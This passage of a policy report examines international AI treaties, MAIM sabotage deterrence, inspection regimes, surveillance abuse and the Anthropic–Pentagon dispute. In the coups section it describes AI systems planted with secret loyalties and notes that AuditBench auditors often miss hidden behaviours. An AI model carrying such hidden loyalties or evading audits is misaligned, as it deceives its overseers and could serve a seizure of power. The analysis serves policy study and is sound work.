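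4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. A member could take them on its own initiative if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members, including the one under attack, would promise not to retaliate.

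The Council's voting rule is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every Council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body learns. But if one country suspected the other and could not get an inspection, it would have to rely on its spies and ultimately on the threat of an attack.

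Even perfect inspections would not stop a country that openly left the agreement. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and complete a run of 10^26 in 29 days. Inspectors there would notice immediately, but they could only report it. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them, which might take a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to let countries keep the chips so people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good inspections and a firm response would be enough.

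The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems and a closely monitored international project was ready to proceed. They acknowledge that no government is currently willing to sign such a treaty, so they propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

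### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, doubt that rival powers would keep a voluntary moratorium. Armies want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that a nuclear power will not attack another that can destroy it in return.

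Suppose one country tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the AI, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them, for example by using the AI to locate their nuclear submarines. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so they have good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. The country can foresee this and should decide not to try.

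Rivals would have several ways to interfere, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read the developer's internal messages and hack its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data, steal weights or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply |
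| Physical attack | Strike the data centre or its power station |
| Wider conflict | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists. No country can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a developer might never realise somebody had sabotaged one. That makes covert sabotage less risky for the attacker but also a poor deterrent, since a country that blames its own engineers will try again.

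To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. They also want large data centres built far from cities, and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. The model for this is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand inspections, because an owner who could prove that a data centre ran only a chatbot would be less likely to have it sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary.

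The proposals have a good deal in common, since the treaty permits air strikes and MAIM's supporters want inspections. They differ most over which AI projects to stop. The treaty sets a numerical limit, which would stop a lot of harmless work along with the dangerous work. MAIM would let companies continue until a project became "destabilizing", but each country would judge that for itself.

### Can rivals see enough to know when to act?

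A country that misjudged a rival's progress could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that both errors are likely. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret the evidence. The agencies would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, many with several sites.

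A country that spies on a rival to check its progress can also steal its methods. The rival cannot tell which of these a spy came to do, so it has good reason to treat every spy as a thief. This encourages secrecy, which leads to more misjudgements.

The high stakes make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks falling permanently under a rival's control would be 100 times as bad as the retaliation an attack would provoke. If it expected sabotage to work, it would attack whenever it put the chance of a decisive breakthrough above 1%, by the same reasoning as for a domestic shutdown order. Up to 99 of every 100 such attacks would then hit projects that were not about to produce a breakthrough. The rival, knowing how nervous the government was, might attack first.

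The Hugging Face break-in adds to these doubts, because OpenAI's managers did not know about the attack on 14 July. A spy who read every message between them that day would have learned nothing about it. American companies also reportedly hold much stronger models than they have released, so a foreign government cannot judge their progress from public products.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by calling for inspections, so that countries need not rely on espionage alone. They suggest that AI inspectors could eventually do some of the inspecting while protecting secrets. AI Frontiers replies that such tools might not exist until it is too late. A better defence of MAIM, at least for now, is that an attempt at superintelligence would probably need an enormous data centre that rivals could see. This defence weakens if developers learn to spread training over many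 sites or use fewer chips.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that countries would act even with good information. Deterrence requires each side to believe that superintelligence is close, that its rival believes this too, and that the rival would risk a war to stop it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz is also unsure what a few months of sabotage would achieve, since developers keep backups. He still thinks governments should have the option ready.

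History mostly supports his doubts. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. This delayed the programme but did not end it, and fifteen years later both countries were bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States do, so a strike on a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous, and either would find it very hard to keep the draft treaty's promise not to retaliate.

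### What arms inspections suggest

Rival powers have let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has around 100 inspectors.

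*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026, compares 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms treaties. In treaties with only two members, the members inspected each other directly in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international institution in 5%. Treaties with more members used such inspectors 47% of the time. Mutual visits are much harder to organise among a hundred countries than between two, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

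An agreement between the United States and China could therefore begin with direct inspections, but it would probably need an international inspectorate as it grew. The draft treaty has elements of both. It also forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and similar means of observation, or to hide things from those means of observation. All ten non-interference clauses that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found were in two-member treaties, so such a clause would be new for a worldwide agreement.

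They also report that countries have not used formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. An accuser risks losing benefits such as trade or good relations with the protector, while every member shares the benefit of exposing a cheat. In Syria, for example, international investigators found that government forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but no member demanded a challenge inspection, and Russia consistently defended the Syrian government.

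The evidence for this pattern is limited, however. The Uppsala post gives no figures for it, and no member of the chemical weapons treaty has demanded a challenge inspection of an unprotected country either. Some members may have preferred other methods, such as the special investigations in Syria. But an AI treaty would have to work against the United States and China, which need no protector, so it would be unwise to rely on smaller countries to accuse them.

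Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose taking that decision away from governments. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus measurements that operators volunteered. If the data looked suspicious enough, the treaty would automatically require an inspection, without any country having to make an accusation. Adding such a rule to the draft treaty would remove the Council's veto over inspections, at least on paper.

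Automatic triggers would cause false alarms too. A network that monitored 1,000 large data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month would trigger 120 unnecessary inspections a year. If most of those were in the United States, they would far exceed the draft treaty's limit of 20 per country. Inspectors could begin with a question or a remote check and visit only if that didn't resolve the concern. A government could still turn them away, but this would be harder to excuse than rejecting a rival's accusation, because the government would be refusing to follow a rule it had accepted.

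AI would also be harder to inspect than weapons. The same chips can train a medical model or a hacking tool, so inspectors could not simply test for a banned substance. They would have to revise their procedures constantly, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. By contrast, the 1997 rules for chemical inspections still largely work.

Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. International arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This problem, at least, is fairly cheap to solve. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 3% of what a company that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI development.

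### What governments have agreed so far

International declarations still fall far short of either design. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This promise goes further than the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which does not clearly cover internal models, but a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

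The published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new supporters, which probably explains the extra countries.

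The United States and China did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, no deadlines, and no right to inspect a data centre or count chips. Developers need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse.

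The word "verification" appears in only some versions of the declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include it in a list of areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text has the same list without it. The difference has no legal effect, since the declaration creates no system of verification.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he called on countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should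 agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Governments are paying more attention to AI. At this year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But UN Secretary-General António Guterres cannot compel countries to negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. In September, President Trump instead brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

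If the United States and China joined, a framework agreed by late 2027 could realistically include incident reports, chip registers and visits to declared data centres, but not yet reliable checks on what the chips were computing.

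## How could these powers be abused, and what could limit them?

Even under a treaty, national governments would do most of the watching and enforcing, and they have misused both kinds of power before.

Surveillance tends to spread to new targets. Officials who read a developer's logs for signs of dangerous AI will also see its customers' conversations, and the police and the tax office may want copies. Under certain conditions, American law lets the FBI search messages that intelligence agencies collect by targeting foreigners abroad. A court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches, including some for racial-justice protesters and for donors to a congressional campaign.

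Officials with the power to stop AI could also use that power against critics or a favoured company's competitors. For a company that earned $50 billion a year from the affected models, an 18-day suspension like the one in June would cost about $2.5 billion. An official might win large concessions from such a company just by hinting at a suspension.

A regulator can also become too friendly with the industry. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators found that aviation regulators had delegated too much of the safety assessment to Boeing. AI developers employ most of the experts a regulator would need and can offer its staff better-paid jobs. The largest developers might also persuade it to write rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

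Collecting secrets in one place attracts thieves. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, probably working for China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A regulator with reports on every leading AI model would be a tempting target, even more so if it held the models' weights, as Senator Hawley's bill would allow.

At worst, a ruler could use the whole system to stay in power permanently. A country can fire a corrupt official or fix a database that leaks only while people are free to complain about them.

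### Fewer people to watch and to obey

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or one employee or informer for every 60 people. It still could not monitor everyone, because a person had to read each letter and listen to each call.

AI largely removes that limit. Suppose a government wanted to read 20 messages a day from each of 340 million Americans. At 30 seconds a message, it would need about 7 million people reading eight hours every day. Anthropic's Clio tool sorted conversations for less than a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, the same job would cost about $1.2 billion a year, compared with the around $100 billion a year the United States already spends on intelligence.

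A search for particular people would cost more and raise many false alarms, but these would deter only officials who care about them. A government that wants to frighten its critics can tolerate far more mistakes than a court can.

A government may not need to intercept anything. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life, and do this for everyone.

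Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup requires. They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly deploy AI that obeys only him. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in AI that the government or army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

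Today's AI can't replace an army, so the need for people who follow orders is disappearing more slowly than the need for people who carry out surveillance. Secret loyalties in AI systems are a more immediate concern, because in *AuditBench* AI auditors often failed to find hidden behaviours even in fairly small models.

### Could the protection cause a catastrophe?

Bostrom himself warned that a surveillance system built for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Some of his critics also argue that such a system might not prevent the catastrophe that justified it. A state that can watch everyone may stay rich and powerful whether or not it stops engineered pandemics. Its leaders might also decide that an occasional attack was useful because it reminded people why they needed protection.

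A system meant to prevent extinction gives its leaders an unusually good excuse for never giving up power. If they say that even a brief gap in surveillance could kill everybody, an election that might end the surveillance would look reckless. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have lost control partly because their subjects and officials could see freer countries doing better. Under a worldwide system, people would have no freer country to compare with their own.

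Even a small yearly risk of permanent dictatorship adds up. If a monitoring system had a 0.2% chance each year of becoming one, the chance over 50 years would be almost 10%. The system might still be worthwhile if it prevented a larger risk of extinction, but nobody can measure either risk well.

Restrictions on AI can make a coup easier or harder, depending on whether the government exempts itself. If officials keep the strongest models off the market but let the army and intelligence services use them, they create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. A halt that also bound the government's own laboratories would deny these tools to would-be dictators, including those who run AI companies. The draft treaty is meant to impose a halt of this kind, although it gives much authority to the two governments on its council.

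Surveillance might also produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises many of those who want to destroy civilisation, and that expanded policing could do the same even if officials mean well. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's argument rather than a criticism of it.

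A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the arithmetic is worth taking seriously. If 1,000 people want to cause a catastrophe and the system stops 99.9% of them, one gets through on average. If the system radicalises another 1,000 people, that average rises to two.

### How long would light monitoring stay light?

Supporters of chip tracking reply that these fears concern a very different policy, since a register of large data centres does not put microphones in people's homes. This is a good reply today, but it would be weaker if a dangerous project needed fewer chips.

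Suppose, as before, that a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 operations to train. The table shows how many H100s could train it in a year, and what they would cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

| Years from now | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 chips ($250 million) | 7,900 chips ($250 million) |
| 2 | 880 chips ($27 million) | 79 chips ($2.5 million) |
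| 4 | 98 chips ($3 million) | 1 chip ($31,000) |
| 6 | 11 chips ($340,000) | 1 chip, for three days |

At the threefold rate, officials would need to track only companies and large institutions for about four years. After six years, they would have to track clusters that cost about as much as a house. At the tenfold rate, they would have to do so in less than three years. If the capability initially required ten times as much computing, they would have about two more years at the threefold rate and one more at the tenfold rate.

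Even then, tracking could remain fairly unobtrusive if officials recorded only who owned each chip, as they do with cars. It would become much more intrusive if they checked what every small cluster was computing, because the owner might be analysing medical records or writing a political speech. The reply also covers only the training of new models, not the use of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

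### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over AI surveillance led the US government to use national security powers against Anthropic, an American AI developer. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Their contract terms allowed work such as offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

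Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit, because the law had not caught up with what AI could do with purchased data. Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide how the military used its tools. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would need to call the company in real time for an exception. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable its software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that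 use.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the resulting court cases, makes the democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer says a company may decline the government's business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious objection, since nobody elected Anthropic. But if AI reduces the number of people who can refuse an order, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left. That check is fragile because the government can use another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

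On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

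Anthropic sued in two courts, under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Her final ruling on 27 August also went mostly in Anthropic's favour. She noted that Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

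The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

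The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the broadest orders. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but it does not explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its bookkeeping.

The June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the same suspicion of retaliation. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it, and officials also blocked another company's release that month. The law scholar Jessica Tillipman told Breaking Defense (2026) that both sides might use the order in court, the government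 to portray Anthropic as risky and Anthropic to argue that officials were singling it out. Retaliation is plausible but unproven, and it is hard to test for because the order included so little explanation.

### Legal safeguards

A law that lets officials act only on narrow grounds protects critics and competitors. The two Anthropic rulings show how much the wording matters. The law in the San Francisco case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "maliciously" add unwanted functions. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026)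 reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

An AI law could list the events that justify an order, such as an unauthorised training run above a fixed limit, and state that criticising the government or refusing a contract is never one of them. Such a list can fail if courts read it loosely. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court's majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's words indicated that it had different threats in mind. But a very narrow list may leave out the next kind of dangerous AI.

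Warrants are a better protection against surveillance of the public. Officials could inspect a registered data centre under ordinary regulatory powers but would need a judge's permission to read a particular customer's conversations. But judges may approve nearly every request. The secret American court that authorises intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though officials often revised weak ones first. A government can also avoid needing a warrant by buying the data. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop much of this, but the Senate did not.

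Judicial review lets a company challenge a dishonest order, but it is slow. Judge Lin issued a temporary block 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took more than five months. The judges in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation because they did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By the time they ruled in September, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed.

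Judges also hesitate to second-guess officials on security. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told judges the Pentagon could stop buying Claude without imposing a damaging supply-risk label. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break to avoid delay and uncertainty. A law could help by requiring officials to give written reasons at once and requiring a first hearing within days. Judges would need security clearances and technical advisers, or they might still defer to the officials.

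Dividing authority makes it harder for one person to seize the whole system. One body could collect information, another could issue a short suspension, and a third would have to approve anything longer. But separate offices help only if they are willing to disagree. After Trump's post in February, agencies across the government began dropping Claude within days, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress set up to be independent of the president. At least one of the approvals should therefore come from a court or from Congress. Waiting for that approval would slow the response to an emergency, so a single official should be able to order the first short suspension.

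Expiry dates make it harder for a temporary power to become permanent, but governments can remove them or keep extending them. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025. A suspension that ends automatically unless officials present new evidence would be a stronger protection than one they can renew by signing a form. Records should also have expiry dates, since a government that loses the right to collect conversations may still hold billions of old ones.

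Public reporting helps guard against both regulatory capture and the spread of surveillance. If a regulator published how many inspections, searches and suspensions it had carried out, and how many alarms were false, outsiders could see whether it was ignoring large developers or searching more and more ordinary users. Secrecy can prevent this scrutiny. For years the National Security Agency collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of the PATRIOT Act, and most people learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Some information about AI should be kept secret, such as how to remove a model's safeguards, but a regulator can delay publishing those details and still publish the totals.

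### Answering one question without seeing the data

Officials often collect far more information than they need because they have no other way to find the part that matters. Cryptography can sometimes avoid this. Suppose a regulator has a secret list of suspected smugglers and wants to know whether any of them bought chips from a particular company. With a method called private set intersection, neither side has to show the other its list:

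1. Both sides use the same public rule to turn each name into a large number. The regulator picks a secret exponent a, and the seller picks a secret exponent b.
2. The regulator raises each suspect's number x to the power a, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, and sends the results. The seller raises these to the power b and returns them in the same order.
3. The seller raises each customer's number y to the power b in the same way and sends the results. The regulator raises these to the power a.
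4. The regulator looks for matches. If a suspect is also a customer, x = y, so (x^a)^b = (y^b)^a.

The regulator learns which suspects are customers but nothing about the other customers except how many there are. The seller learns only the length of the regulator's list. A thief who broke into the regulator's computers could not steal the seller's customer list, because the regulator never has it. The sealed AI inspectors described earlier would apply the same principle to harder questions, such as whether a training run used a banned method.

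This limits theft and the gradual spread of surveillance, but it does little to stop an official from asking an improper question. A regulator could add journalists to its list of suspects and learn which of them are customers. It could also learn the seller's whole customer list by submitting the name of every company in the country. Someone outside the regulator, probably a judge, would therefore have to approve each list, limit its length and keep a copy for later audits. The seller could also deliberately leave out a customer, so inspectors would still need to compare some of its sales with its deliveries.
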